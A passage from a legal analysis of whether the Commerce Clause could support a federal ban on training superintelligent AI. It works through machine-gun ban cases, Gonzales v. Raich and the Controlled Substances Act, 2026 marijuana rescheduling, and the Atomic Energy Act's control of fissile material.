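Higginbotham also remarked that one would expect national regulation of bazookas, plastic explosives and plutonium. A lawyer defending a ban on superintelligence might want to quote this, but Higginbotham had already found a link to the drug trade when he used the destructive power of machine guns to show that the ban did not intrude on a traditional state concern. Jones's opinion quotes the Third Circuit's answer to any broader claim: "The dangerousness of the object is not the source of Congressional power."

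### Stewart's homemade machine guns

*United States v. Stewart*, unlike *Rybar* and the full court's decision in *Kirk*, centred on a person who had built his own guns. Robert Stewart sold parts kits for .50-calibre rifles from Arizona and advertised them online. An undercover ATF agent bought some and concluded that a buyer could readily turn them into illegal firearms. Agents then searched Stewart's home and found 31 guns, including five machine guns that he had machined and assembled himself. A jury convicted him of possessing the machine guns and of possessing firearms after an earlier felony conviction.

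In 2003 a divided Ninth Circuit panel reversed the five machine-gun convictions. Judge Alex Kozinski held that *Rambo* did not control the case, because Stewart had obtained his guns without an illegal transfer. The government pointed out that some of the parts had crossed state lines. Kozinski replied that almost everything people own contains something that has travelled in commerce, so a rule based on parts would put no limit on the Commerce Clause. The same objection would apply to a training ban justified solely by the fact that the developer's chips came from another state.

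Kozinski then found that Stewart's guns did not substantially affect interstate commerce. He reasoned that possessing a machine gun was not economic activity and that the statute had neither findings nor a jurisdictional element. He distinguished *Wickard* on the ground that a farmer who could not grow wheat would probably have to buy some, while there was no reason to think Stewart would have bought a machine gun if the law had stopped him from building one. His homemade guns therefore did not affect demand in the commercial market. The court upheld his conviction for possessing firearms as a felon, rejecting his Second Amendment argument.

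The government asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. In June 2005, a week after deciding *Raich*, the Court vacated the ruling and told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider it in light of that case. Such an order does not decide who is right, but *Raich* had upheld federal power over marijuana that people grew for themselves, which made it hard for Kozinski to reach the same result again.

He wrote for the panel again in 2006 and this time upheld the convictions. *Raich* had changed the analysis in several ways:

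- The court had to consider all homemade machine guns together, so it no longer mattered that Stewart's own guns were unusual or that he would never have bought one.
- The government did not have to prove an actual effect on the market. It was enough that Congress could rationally have expected homemade guns to enter that market and affect supply and demand.
- Federal law regulates firearms in detail, and the ban on possession could be upheld as part of that larger scheme even though Congress had made no specific findings about it.

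The second *Stewart* decision is the closest machine-gun precedent for a ban on production, because it upheld the conviction of a man who made machine guns and kept them. It is binding in California, where several of the largest AI developers have their headquarters. A developer there that trained a model for internal use would have trouble arguing that the training run had no effect on commerce. A stronger argument would be that Congress had no broader regulatory scheme for AI comparable to the one for firearms.

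*Raich* also disposed of part of Jones's argument. The Court applied *Wickard* to a market that Congress wanted to abolish, so it no longer matters much that section 922(o) leaves no lawful market in new guns. Her point about tracing still has some force for factory-made guns with serial numbers, but it is weak for guns that people make secretly at home, which need not have serial numbers. Higginbotham had also noted that owners could convert some models with very simple tools.

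The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Federal Government's "Police Power" and the Takings Clause* argues that possession is not economic activity, even under *Raich*. It also objects that Flaum misdescribed *Wickard* as a case about possessing wheat. Filburn was growing the wheat, which is economic activity, and *Raich* likewise counted producing a commodity as economic. If this is right, Congress may have chosen wording in 1986 that is harder to defend. A ban on making machine guns would regulate production directly, while section 922(o) reaches it through a ban on possession. On this view, a drafter who wants to ban AI training would do better to name the training itself than to rely on a ban on possessing the weights.

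### The new challenge in the Fifth Circuit

The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Commerce Clause supports section 922(o). It has declined to hear challenges such as *Rambo*, and its order in *Stewart* only sent the case back to the lower court. After 2006 the question seemed settled in practice, but several Fifth Circuit judges recently reopened it in a case where the defendant had not raised it.

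In May 2023, Jamaion Wilson paid $300 for a gun at a Texas petrol station, discovered it was fake, and shot the seller dead. He used a pistol with a "Glock switch," a device that makes a handgun fire automatically, and later pleaded guilty to possessing a machine gun. On appeal he argued only that the ban violated the Second Amendment. A Fifth Circuit panel rejected that argument in January 2026 because it was bound by an earlier decision of the same court.

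Judge Don Willett wrote that decision but added a separate opinion attacking the ban on other grounds. He criticised *Knutson*, which had upheld the ban mainly because Congress had taxed machine guns and licensed gun dealers for decades. Willett argued that Congress can tax almost anything, since courts do not ask whether a tax has a hidden regulatory purpose, and that courts usually let it license businesses engaged in interstate trade. If a tax and a licence are enough to justify a ban, he reasoned, Congress can ban anything by taxing and licensing it first. He also rejected aggregation here because he considers gun possession non-economic. He added that a ruling against the ban would not legalise machine guns everywhere, because 34 states prohibit possession themselves.

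Willett's point about steps is a strong objection to treating history as sufficient reason to uphold the statute. It is weaker against the comprehensive-scheme argument, which depends on whether local exceptions would undercut the present regulation, not on how long Congress has been regulating. *Knutson* relied on both the history and Flaum's opinion, so a court that overruled *Knutson* could still uphold the statute on *Raich*'s reasoning.

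On April 30, 2026, the full Fifth Circuit voted ten to seven not to rehear *United States of America v. Jamaion Wilson*. Willett said he voted against rehearing because Wilson had never made the Commerce Clause argument and judges should not make it for him. But he called *Knutson* "dubious" and said he would welcome full-court review in an appropriate case. Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod and Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan joined him. Judge James Ho, who wanted to rehear the case immediately, counted nine judges who seemed to see problems with the court's precedents. Most of that disagreement concerned the Second Amendment, so his count does not establish that nine judges would vote against Congress's commerce power.

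Second Amendment challenges have had some success in trial courts. In *United States v. Morgan* (2024), a Kansas federal judge dismissed machine-gun charges. But appeals courts have continued to uphold the ban, as the Fifth Circuit did in *Wilson* and the Eleventh Circuit in *United States v. Alsenat* (2026).

The Supreme Court will not rule on the Commerce Clause in Wilson's case either. The *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Itoh 2026), docketed as No. 26-5198, raises only the Second Amendment. It asks the justices to hold the case until they decide *Viramontes v. Cook County* and *Grant v. Higgins*. On June 30, the Court agreed to hear those two cases to decide whether people have a right to possess AR-15s and similar semiautomatic rifles (Duke Center for Firearms Law, *SCOTUS Gun Watch 7/6/2026*, 2026).

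In April 2026 the Supreme Court declined to consider a related question about commerce, whether Congress may punish a felon for possessing any gun that has ever crossed a state line. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Beaird v. United States* (2026) lists it as one of three questions in that case. The Court took the case only to consider how much weight judges should give to the commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines, as the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *SCOTUS Gun Watch 4/27/2026* (2026) reports. The commerce question remains open, but the Court showed no hurry to revisit federal power over gun possession.

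A lawsuit in Texas challenges section 922(o) under the Commerce Clause. The Temple Gun Club, which has more than 1,000 members, filed it with three of its members on March 10, 2026. AmmoLand's *Texas Gun Club Files Federal Lawsuit Challenging 1986 Machine Gun Ban* (2026) reports that the case went to Judge Reed O'Connor in Fort Worth. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative research and litigation group that represents the plaintiffs, lists the case as pending (2026).

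The plaintiffs want to convert rifles they already own. Some members have AR-15s made in San Antonio, and the club's gunsmiths have the milling equipment to alter them. Nobody would have to sell a gun or send one out of Texas. The facts are well chosen because they remove the transfer on which *Rambo* and the *Kirk* panel relied, and because none of the plaintiffs has a criminal record.

The Texas Public Policy Foundation concedes in its complaint that *Knutson* requires O'Connor to rule against its clients. It aims to reach the full Fifth Circuit, which can overrule *Knutson*. When the foundation filed suit, it counted six active judges who had questioned federal bans on gun possession. Elrod has since joined Willett's criticism, making seven of seventeen. The plaintiffs would need nine votes, and some of the seven were writing about felons' guns, not machine guns.

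They would also have to show that *Raich* does not control their case, since no appeals court can overrule it. Their best argument is probably that keeping a gun is not economic activity and that Congress never made the ban part of a larger scheme. But they also say they want to make the guns, and under *Raich*, production is economic activity. The government can reply by quoting their description of the milling equipment.

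If the plaintiffs won in the Fifth Circuit, the decision would conflict with the second *Stewart* ruling and the cases from the 1990s, and the Supreme Court would probably have to resolve the conflict. A broad ruling against the ban could also threaten section 922(x), which forbids people under 18 to possess handguns and also has no jurisdictional element. The Tenth Circuit ruled on that section in August 2026. A narrower ruling might strike down section 922(o) only because Congress adopted it without findings or explanation. Congress could then pass the ban again with both, and a training ban that had them from the start would be less exposed to the same challenge.

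## The Controlled Substances Act's ban on production

The Controlled Substances Act is a long statute that bans making drugs such as heroin and LSD and licenses other drug production. It opens with findings on why local manufacture matters to interstate trade, whereas Congress banned new machine guns in a brief floor amendment without findings about commerce. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court applied the Act to home-grown marijuana. The decision is the strongest precedent for federal power over people who make something and never sell it.

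### From drug taxes to a closed system

Before 1970, federal drug control relied mainly on the power to tax. The Harrison Narcotics Act of 1914 required people who produced or sold cocaine and opiates to register with the federal government and pay a tax. The Marihuana Tax Act of 1937 did much the same for marijuana, with taxes and paperwork heavy enough to largely shut down the legal trade. Anyone who complied also risked giving state prosecutors evidence of a crime. Partly for that reason, the Supreme Court held parts of the 1937 Act unconstitutional in *Leary v. United States* (1969).

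In 1970 Congress repealed most earlier federal drug laws and passed the Controlled Substances Act under its commerce power. Section 841 makes it a crime to manufacture, distribute or dispense a controlled drug except as the Act authorises, and section 844 does the same for simple possession. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court called this a "closed regulatory system", in which only authorised people may handle a drug at any point between the factory and the patient.

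The Act sorts drugs into five schedules according to their medical uses, their potential for abuse and their effects on the body and mind. Schedule I is for drugs with a high potential for abuse, no accepted medical use and no accepted safety even under a doctor's supervision. Schedule II drugs, such as morphine, also have a high potential for abuse, but doctors may prescribe them. Controls generally loosen from Schedule II to Schedule V. Congress wrote the first lists, putting 42 opiates, 22 opium derivatives and 17 hallucinogens, including marijuana, in Schedule I. The attorney general may add drugs, remove them or move them between schedules after consulting the health secretary.

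Every lawful manufacturer must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), keep records and guard its stock against theft. For drugs in Schedules I and II, section 826 adds annual production quotas. The DEA estimates how much of each drug the country will need for medicine, research, industry, export and reserve stocks. It then sets a national total and gives each registered manufacturer a share. Even a registered company breaks the law if it exceeds its share. These quotas work much like the wheat quotas in *Wickard*, but they are meant to keep surplus drugs away from illegal buyers, while the wheat quotas were meant to raise prices.

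Some production of Schedule I drugs is legal. Scientists may use these drugs in federally approved research and manufacturers may register to supply them, so the DEA sets yearly production quotas even for heroin and LSD. Anyone else who makes them commits a crime. The ban is therefore the strictest tier of a licensing scheme, which makes it easier to defend as part of regulating a market. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would have a partly similar structure. Its new department would license the development of advanced AI, but superintelligence would be illegal for everyone, apparently with no exception for approved research.

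### The findings on local production

In section 801, Congress found that manufacture, distribution and possession of drugs have "a substantial and direct effect upon interstate commerce" even when they are local. It reasoned that many drugs cross state lines after manufacture, that drugs sold locally have usually just arrived from another state, and that drugs in someone's possession commonly have too. Congress also found that local distribution and possession add to the interstate traffic.

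The fifth finding is the most useful for a ban on production. Congress found that drugs made and distributed within a state "cannot be differentiated" from drugs made and distributed across state lines, so separate controls for each would not be feasible. This enforcement problem applies even to a grower who never sells anything, because an officer who finds a bag of marijuana cannot tell where it came from. In the sixth finding, Congress concluded that federal control of local activity is essential to controlling the interstate trade.

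Congress gave no figures to support its findings in the Act, and none of the findings mentions marijuana. The Act also has no jurisdictional element, as the Ninth Circuit observed when it considered the ban in 2003. A bill copied from the Act would give reasons why local production matters but very little evidence.

### Monson's six plants

California voters legalised medical marijuana in 1996 by passing Proposition 215. Diane Monson, who had back pain and muscle spasms, grew her own on a doctor's recommendation. On August 15, 2002, county deputies and DEA agents came to her home. The county officials concluded that she was complying with California law, but after a three-hour standoff the federal agents seized and destroyed all six of her plants.

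Angel Raich was too ill to grow marijuana, so two caregivers, who joined the lawsuit as "John Does," grew it for her in California for free. Her doctor said that other medicines did not work for her and that going without marijuana could kill her. She and Monson asked a federal court to stop the government from enforcing the Act against them. They challenged the Act only as it applied to people who grew, obtained or used marijuana for medical purposes under California law, and did not dispute that Congress had the power to pass it.

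The trial court refused the patients' request, but the Ninth Circuit ruled for them by two votes to one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the appeals court first defined the activity narrowly, as the non-commercial growing, possession and use of marijuana within one state, for personal medical purposes, on a doctor's advice and in accordance with state law. It then applied the four considerations from *Lopez* and *Morrison*. It found that the activity was not economic, that the Act had no jurisdictional element, and that the effect on interstate trade was doubtful. The court accepted that Congress's findings favoured the government, but gave them little weight because they dealt with drug trafficking in general.

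The outcome depended heavily on how narrowly the activity was defined. Patients who grow a few plants under a doctor's supervision may well have little effect on the national market, but all the people who grow marijuana at home plainly could together have a large one. The dissenting judge saw no way to distinguish the patients' crop from Filburn's wheat.

### The majority's reasoning

The Supreme Court reversed, 6–3. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for five justices, including Kennedy, who had voted to strike down the school-zone gun law in *Lopez*. Justice Antonin Scalia, another member of the *Lopez* majority, agreed with the result for different reasons.

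Stevens began with *Wickard*. Like Filburn, the patients were producing a fungible, or interchangeable, commodity with an established interstate market. The government estimated that Americans had spent $10.5 billion on marijuana in 2000. High demand could draw home-grown marijuana into that market, as high prices could have drawn in Filburn's wheat. The wheat would have frustrated a policy of supporting prices, while the marijuana would frustrate a policy of eliminating the market. Stevens held that this difference had no constitutional importance because the power to regulate trade in a product includes the power to prohibit it.

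Stevens then explained why *Lopez* and *Morrison* did not help the patients. He used a 1966 dictionary's definition of economics as "the production, distribution, and consumption of commodities." Under that definition, growing marijuana is economic activity even if the grower consumes the whole crop, while carrying a gun near a school is not. The challengers in *Lopez* and *Morrison* had also attacked a whole statute or provision, while Raich and Monson wanted the Court to exempt them from a statute they accepted as valid. Stevens answered that when Congress may regulate a class of activities, courts have no power to exempt individual cases because they are trivial.

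The patients argued that California law kept them separate from the illegal market. Stevens thought Congress could reasonably doubt that. California doctors could recommend marijuana for any illness it relieved, with no fixed dose or end date, and some cities let patients keep far more than they needed. Raich used 2.5 ounces a week but could legally hold up to three pounds in Oakland, about 19 weeks' supply. Patients and caregivers were also unlikely to grow exactly what they needed and stop when they recovered. State permission also made no difference, because valid federal law overrides state law.

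Because the Court applied rational-basis review, the government did not have to prove that medical growers affected the national market. Stevens held that Congress could reasonably have believed that leaving local production and possession unregulated would open a "gaping hole" in the Act, because local marijuana is hard to tell from the rest and might be diverted to illegal buyers. Congress also did not need a specific finding about medical marijuana. Stevens thought it impractical to demand one for every substance, since the Act had placed 80 other drugs in Schedule I alone.

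Stevens also wrote that banning the manufacture or possession of an article of commerce within one state is a rational and commonly used way to regulate trade in it. In a footnote he listed federal bans concerning eagles, biological weapons, nuclear material, certain plastic explosives and contraband cigarettes. He did not rule on any of these laws, and he left out the machine-gun ban. But the list suggests that he did not think such bans needed a special justification.

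The opinion gives two grounds for upholding a production ban. First, production is economic activity, so a court can consider its total effect on the market. Second, controlling local production is an essential part of a larger regulatory scheme. Stevens did not say whether either ground would be enough alone. A defender of a stand-alone ban would have to rely on the first and hope that a court did not treat the Act's licensing rules as necessary to the result.

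### Scalia's concurrence

Scalia's argument did not depend on home growing being an economic activity. He reasoned that a local activity that affects interstate commerce is not itself interstate commerce, so Congress's power to regulate it cannot come from the Commerce Clause alone. It comes from the Necessary and Proper Clause, which also lets Congress take measures reasonably adapted to making its regulation of interstate commerce effective. Congress may therefore sometimes regulate a local activity that is not economic and does not substantially affect interstate commerce.

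Scalia drew on *Darby*, the 1941 minimum-wage case, in which the Court let Congress make employers keep records of purely local transactions. Officials needed the records to enforce the wage law, so the Court did not ask whether the record-keeping itself had an economic effect. Scalia reasoned the same way about drugs. Congress had decided to eliminate the interstate market in Schedule I drugs, which it clearly could do, and banning local manufacture and possession was an appropriate means to that end. Home-grown marijuana, he wrote, was "never more than an instant from the interstate market," so it did not matter that simple possession is non-economic.

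Under this theory, Congress can use the power only alongside a regulation of an interstate market, and only for measures that make the regulation effective. Scalia said the school-zone gun law failed because it was not an essential part of any such regulation. He also accepted that a law cannot violate state sovereignty, for example by ordering state officials to carry out a federal programme.

Because Stevens had a majority without Scalia's vote, Scalia's opinion is not binding. A government lawyer prosecuting a laboratory that trained a model but never sold it could still use the opinion to avoid arguing over whether the training was economic. The lawyer would first have to identify a federal regulation of the interstate AI market that such training would undermine.

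### O'Connor and Thomas in dissent

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's dissent, most of which Rehnquist and Thomas joined, objected above all to letting Congress define the activity that courts would examine. If a ban on local activity survives whenever it is part of a broad enough statute, she wrote, *Lopez* becomes "nothing more than a drafting guide." Congress could have saved the school-zone law by banning the transfer or possession of guns everywhere in the country. The ruling therefore gave Congress a reason to legislate more broadly than it needed to, even though the doctrine is meant to limit federal power.

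Justice O'Connor, dissenting, called the majority's definition of economic activity "breathtaking." She argued that if Congress can regulate an activity because it replaces a purchase, it can regulate almost everything people do for themselves. Caring for a relative at home replaces paid care, playing charades replaces a cinema ticket, and growing vegetables replaces a trip to the supermarket. The marijuana in this case had never been on sale, and neither had the supplies used to grow it. O'Connor noted that marijuana is very unusual among controlled drugs in this respect. A large training run could hardly be so self-contained, since it depends on chips and other equipment from outside the state.

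O'Connor agreed that courts must look beyond the individual litigant, since otherwise every litigant could claim to be too small to matter. But she wanted objective markers for deciding which people to group together. Federal and state law both distinguish medical from recreational drug use, so she would have considered medical growers separately. Stevens replied that the commerce power cannot depend on why someone uses a drug. He argued that if medical home growing was outside federal power, recreational home growing had to be too.

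O'Connor's best argument was that the government had too little evidence. In *Wickard*, the parties had given the Court agreed figures on the wheat industry, and the wheat programme exempted small growers. In *Raich*, the government cited an estimate of more than 100,000 medical users in California but did not show what share of the illegal market they represented. A federal audit had found that registered patients made up less than 0.5% of the population in four California counties and less than 0.05% in Alaska, Hawaii and Oregon. O'Connor regarded the Act's findings as bare assertions, and she asked why the Court should accept them when it had rejected a far larger record in *Morrison*.

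Stevens could answer that *Morrison* concerned violence, which is not economic activity, while *Raich* concerned the production of a drug with a huge market. That distinction depends on how "economic" is defined, and O'Connor had good reason to think the majority's definition too broad. She was less convincing on enforcement, because she accepted that Congress sometimes needs a zero-tolerance rule for small quantities, and it is hard to see how Congress could always prove that need before trying an exemption.

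Thomas wrote separately that growing and using marijuana at home was neither interstate nor commerce, and that "if Congress can regulate this," it can regulate virtually anything. He accepted that the Necessary and Proper Clause gives Congress some room, but he required a local ban to have an obvious and direct connection to the regulation of interstate trade. He wrote that a general ban on local growing might meet that test because unregulated growers could increase both supply and demand in the interstate market.

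He found no such connection for patients whom California had identified and regulated. They needed a doctor's approval, and the state kept a registry of cardholders and prohibited diversion to other users. He pointed out that nobody claimed morphine prescriptions had ruined federal drug control, and he saw little reason to think supervised marijuana would. Even if some were diverted, he thought it would barely affect a market worth billions of dollars.

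Thomas also argued that a necessary law may still be improper. He thought that if Congress could punish someone for growing six plants because of their connection to interstate trade, its powers would have no meaningful limit and the states would lose their primary responsibility for health and crime. This second argument is much broader and would threaten many production bans, even where local exceptions would undermine them.

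### How secure Raich is now

Thomas, the only member of the 2005 Court still serving, returned to the subject in 2021, when the Court declined to hear *Standing Akimbo v. United States*, a tax dispute involving a Colorado medical-marijuana dispensary. He agreed with that decision but wrote that later federal policies had "greatly undermined" *Raich* (quoted in NORML's *SCOTUS*, 2025). He pointed out that the Justice Department had told prosecutors to leave most state-approved marijuana businesses alone, and that since 2014 Congress had barred the department from spending money to obstruct state medical programmes. He called the result a "half-in, half-out" regime. No other justice joined his statement, and it had no legal effect.

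Four Massachusetts plaintiffs then tried to bring the question back to the Court in *Canna Provisions v. Bondi*. They were a retailer, a farm, the head of a delivery service and Verano, a multistate marijuana company. According to MJBizDaily's *US Supreme Court rejects federal marijuana prohibition challenge*, they argued that *Raich* no longer had a factual basis because so many states had since legalised recreational marijuana. District Judge Mark Mastroianni dismissed the case. He wrote, as quoted by Cannabis Business Times, that the plaintiffs had given him no basis to disregard the broad reading of the Commerce Clause in *Wickard* and *Raich*. The First Circuit affirmed in 2025.

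The plaintiffs' argument about changed facts was serious, but their challenge was weaker than Raich and Monson's because they ran businesses that sold marijuana, which Raich and Monson had never done. If Congress can regulate six plants grown for personal use, it is hard to argue that it cannot regulate a chain of shops. The plaintiffs also needed lower courts to depart from a Supreme Court decision that directly covered their conduct, which lower courts may not do even if they think the facts have changed.

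The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supported their petition to the Supreme Court. In *Brief of the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioners*, Berry, Skorup and Xenos (2025) asked the justices to reconsider the rule that Congress may regulate local economic activity whenever there is any rational basis for doing so. A stricter test would affect the regulation of far more than marijuana.

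The Court refused to hear the case on December 15, 2025. The petition did not get the four votes it needed, according to JURIST's *US Supreme Court declines to hear challenge to federal marijuana laws* (2025). The law firm Harris Sliwoski notes that no justice, not even Thomas, published a dissent or comment. A refusal does not endorse the lower court's decision, and the justices may have thought this case was a poor one for deciding the issue. *Raich* still binds every lower court, though opponents have another chance to challenge it in the home-distilling litigation.

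### The 2026 change to marijuana's status

In April 2026 the Justice Department announced an order that gave part of the marijuana industry a lawful place in the federal system (Justice Department, 2026). The order moved marijuana in products approved by the Food and Drug Administration, and marijuana covered by a state medical licence, from Schedule I to Schedule III. Recreational marijuana remains in Schedule I even where a state licenses it (National Law Review, *Marijuana*, 2026). A separate proceeding is considering a wider change, and the parties had filed their final briefs by early November, according to *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (Angell, 2026).

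Someone in Monson's position would probably gain nothing from the order. It covers marijuana under a state licence to manufacture, distribute or dispense, and a patient who grows six plants at home on a doctor's recommendation doesn't normally have one. Anyone who makes a Schedule III drug without federal authorisation also still violates section 841.

The Justice Department's April 2026 cannabis order lets state-licensed businesses register with the DEA, using their state licences as proof that state law authorises their work. The DEA must normally register them unless that would be against the public interest. According to Mondaq's *DOJ's April 2026 Cannabis Order* (2026), the DEA buys each registered grower's crop at a nominal price and sells it back to the same grower at that price plus a fee. The government adopted this unusual arrangement to comply with the 1961 drug treaty, which calls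 for a government agency to buy the whole cannabis crop.

Opponents of rescheduling marijuana have asked the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, to overturn the order. Angell (2026) reports in *Federal Court Rejects Marijuana Opponents' Request To Block Trump's Rescheduling Move* that the court refused in September to suspend the order while the case continues. Final briefs would be due on February 19, 2027, under a proposed schedule in Legal 500's *The Week In Weed* (2026), so the court will not decide soon.

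### Whether tolerated markets weaken the case for a closed system

*Raich* depended on the belief that exempting local marijuana would undermine federal control of the drug trade. The government has since allowed very large exemptions in practice. Shops in about two dozen states with legal recreational markets openly sell marijuana, a Schedule I drug, and federal control of other drugs has not collapsed. This partly supports O'Connor's view that Congress could have managed without prosecuting patients.

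The April order supports the dissenters more directly. National Law Review's *This Space Is Getting Hot* (2026) quotes the attorney general's finding that state medical systems, taken as a whole, have shown "a sustained capacity" to protect public health and prevent diversion. In 2005, Stevens called it a "dubious proposition" that California could separate its patients from the wider market. A patient who challenged the ban today could cite the attorney general's finding against Stevens's view.

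The government can respond that it is extending the closed system to these businesses. On October 30 the DEA issued guidance telling companies with pending applications to trade only with registered businesses or others that had applied on time, and to have compliant suppliers in place by November 29. Three companies sued, saying they would lose customers and suppliers. In a November 23 brief, the Justice Department answered that a closed system is the "entire point" of the Act. *DOJ Tells Federal Appeals Court That State Marijuana Operators Violated Federal Law* (2026), a press release from MMJ International Holdings, quotes the brief. The company is developing its own cannabis medicines and accuses the government of contradicting its April finding.

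The contradiction is smaller than the company claims, because the government can believe that state systems prevent most diversion and still want every business in the chain to be registered. On November 25 the D.C. Circuit temporarily blocked part of the guidance, but MMJ International Holdings' *No DEA Marijuana Registration Number, No Lawful Drug Supply* (2026) notes that the judges said they were not ruling on the merits.

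Courts have not settled whether later toleration affects Congress's power. The government would argue that courts applying rational-basis review consider what Congress could reasonably have believed, and that a president's refusal to enforce a law does not reduce Congress's power to pass it. But in *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), the Court said that a law that depends on particular facts may become open to challenge if those facts cease to exist. Congress's spending restriction also makes it harder to attribute the exemptions entirely to the executive branch.

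The change of facts probably helps medical patients most, because both Congress and the attorney general have treated state programmes as compatible with the federal system. It helps people who make heroin or LSD much less, because no state has allowed open commercial sales of those drugs. Even a successful challenge by patients would therefore leave most of the production ban in place.

Congress could license some AI developers and ban everyone else without creating the same difficulty, since registering some drug manufacturers has never weakened the case for prosecuting unregistered ones. The difficulty would arise if the government openly let some companies train prohibited models without a licence while prosecuting others. A university charged under the ban could then question whether the system required stopping its training run.

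## Federal control of fissile material under the Atomic Energy Act

Congress first regulated fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, in 1946. Until 1954, almost nobody outside the federal government could own the material or a plant for making it. These rules were much stricter than the Controlled Substances Act, which lets a registered company make heroin for research. Their purpose makes them the closest precedent for a ban on superintelligence, because Congress wanted to keep a potentially catastrophic technology out of private hands. However, they are a much weaker legal precedent than *Raich*, because courts seem hardly to have examined Congress's power to impose them.

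### The public monopoly of 1946

The Army had built the first atomic bombs and still ran the programme when Congress began debating whether soldiers or civilians should control it in peacetime. After a bitter debate, the supporters of civilian control won, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946. It created the Atomic Energy Commission, a board of five civilians, and gave it a monopoly.

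The U.S. Congress, in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, used several overlapping rules to secure that monopoly:

- The Commission owned the plants that could produce fissionable material. Nobody else could own such a plant or produce the material without its authority.
- The Commission also owned all the fissionable material in the country, including any that someone might make later. It had to compensate people who lost material in this way.
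- Sixty days after the Act took effect, possessing or transferring the material without the Commission's permission became a crime. So did importing it, exporting it or taking part in its production abroad.
- Nobody could make an atomic weapon without the Commission's authority. The Act's definition of a "person" included other federal agencies, so even the Army needed permission.

The main exception allowed laboratories to own production equipment for research if the Commission thought the equipment was too small to make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. The Commission had to supply enough material for widespread independent research, but could never give one applicant enough to build a bomb. Companies could also run the Commission's plants under contract, subject to frequent inspection. Private firms could still mine uranium, but they needed a licence to transfer the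 ore once it had been mined.

A wilful violation of the bans on production or possession carried up to five years in prison. If the offender meant to injure the United States, a jury could recommend the death penalty.

The New Republic (1947) called the Atomic Energy Commission, with everything it controlled, the country's biggest industrial enterprise, ahead of General Motors and U.S. Steel. In their 1948 book *The Control of Atomic Energy*, James Newman and Byron Miller described atomic energy as an "island of socialism" in a free-enterprise economy. Newman had been counsel to the Senate committee that drafted the law, and Miller was a government lawyer who had worked on it.

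### Licensing in 1954 and private ownership in 1964

By the early 1950s engineers expected reactors to generate electricity, and Congress wanted private companies to build them. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* rewrote the earlier law so that the Commission could license private plants. Section 101 made it unlawful without a licence to make, acquire or possess a reactor or a plant for producing special nuclear material, the Act's term for plutonium and enriched uranium. A commercial licence could last up to 40 years and could not go to a company under foreign control. For research licences, Congress told the Commission to impose only the minimum regulation that defence and public safety required.

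The government still owned all the special nuclear material. A utility could own a reactor, but it paid to use federal fuel, and any plutonium the reactor produced belonged to the United States. The government paid the utility a "fair price" for producing it.

In 1954 Congress also replaced its 1946 criminal ban on producing fissile material with licences for the plants and federal ownership of what they produced. Nobody can make a useful amount of plutonium without a reactor, so controlling the reactor was enough. Congress could similarly license large computing clusters instead of AI training runs. Buying and installing thousands of chips is plainly commercial, even when the owner never sells the resulting model. But a cluster that can train a dangerous model can also run weather forecasts or serve existing models to customers, so licensing clusters would burden much more lawful work than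 licensing enrichment plants does.

In 1964 Congress passed the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act, which let companies own the material. The notes in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code show that the Act repealed the section on federal ownership and removed the finding that such ownership was essential to national defence. The Act also stated that the change did not reduce the government's authority to regulate the material. Congress rewrote the ban on unlicensed possession to apply regardless of who owned the material, and that version is still in force. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now issues the licences.

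Federal control therefore outlasted federal ownership by more than sixty years. This matters for AI because the government does not own the leading models, so a ban on training could not be based on federal ownership.

### The sponsors' comparison of penalties

The sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act liken its 20-year maximum sentence to the penalties for developing nuclear weapons. They are only partly right, because some nuclear crimes carry 20 years but building a nuclear weapon carries a longer sentence.

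| Conduct | Statute | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon | 42 U.S.C. 2272(b) | 25 years to life |
| Doing so and using the weapon, or possessing it and threatening to use it | 42 U.S.C. 2272(b) | 30 years to life |
| Possessing special nuclear material, or a plant to make it, without a licence | 42 U.S.C. 2272(a) | Up to 10 years, or up to life with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation |
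| Taking part in the nuclear weapons programme of a terrorist group or state sponsor of terrorism | 18 U.S.C. 832(a) | Up to 20 years |
| Developing or possessing a radiological weapon | 18 U.S.C. 832(c) | Any term up to life |
| Developing superintelligence, under the bill | Proposed | Up to 20 years |

The sponsors' figure matches the penalty in 18 USC 832 for helping a foreign terrorist power obtain nuclear weapons. The penalties for building a weapon inside the United States are in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, where the minimum sentence is five years longer than the bill's maximum. Congress set that minimum in 2004. Before then, making an atomic weapon without intent to harm the country or help a foreign one carried at most ten years, which is less than the bill's maximum.

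The bill is also harsher than the nuclear laws because recklessness would be enough for a conviction. Under the nuclear laws, prosecutors must show that a person who made an atomic weapon acted knowingly, and that a person who held nuclear material without a licence acted wilfully. Under the bill, a researcher who ignored an obvious risk that a training run would produce superintelligence could go to prison without having intended to produce it.

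The wording of the weapons ban is more useful to a drafter than the length of its prison sentences, which has no bearing on whether Congress may create the crime. In 1954 Congress banned making or possessing an atomic weapon without requiring any link to commerce. The current version, *42 USC 2122*, lists several jurisdictional links. The one most likely to cover a person who builds a bomb at home is that the offence "occurs in or affects interstate or foreign commerce." Congress thus used an ordinary jurisdictional element even for nuclear weapons, where its claim to act for national defence was probably as strong as it will ever be. A ban on AI training could use the same words, though they would help prosecutors least against a university that did not share its model.

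### Which powers Congress invoked

Congress justified the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 on grounds of defence. The Act's opening declaration made "the common defense and security" the paramount objective and did not mention interstate commerce. Congress could have invoked the commerce power, which the Supreme Court had read broadly in *Wickard* four years earlier, but there was no market in plutonium to regulate, because the government had made nearly all of it and sold none.

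The government also had a strong claim as owner, because the Property Clause in Article IV lets Congress manage and dispose of federal property, including plutonium from a federal reactor. The clause is a weaker basis for banning the production of new plutonium with private equipment, because that plutonium would not be federal property until the Act made it so. Congress needed another power to take ownership of it, and the only plausible one it named was defence.

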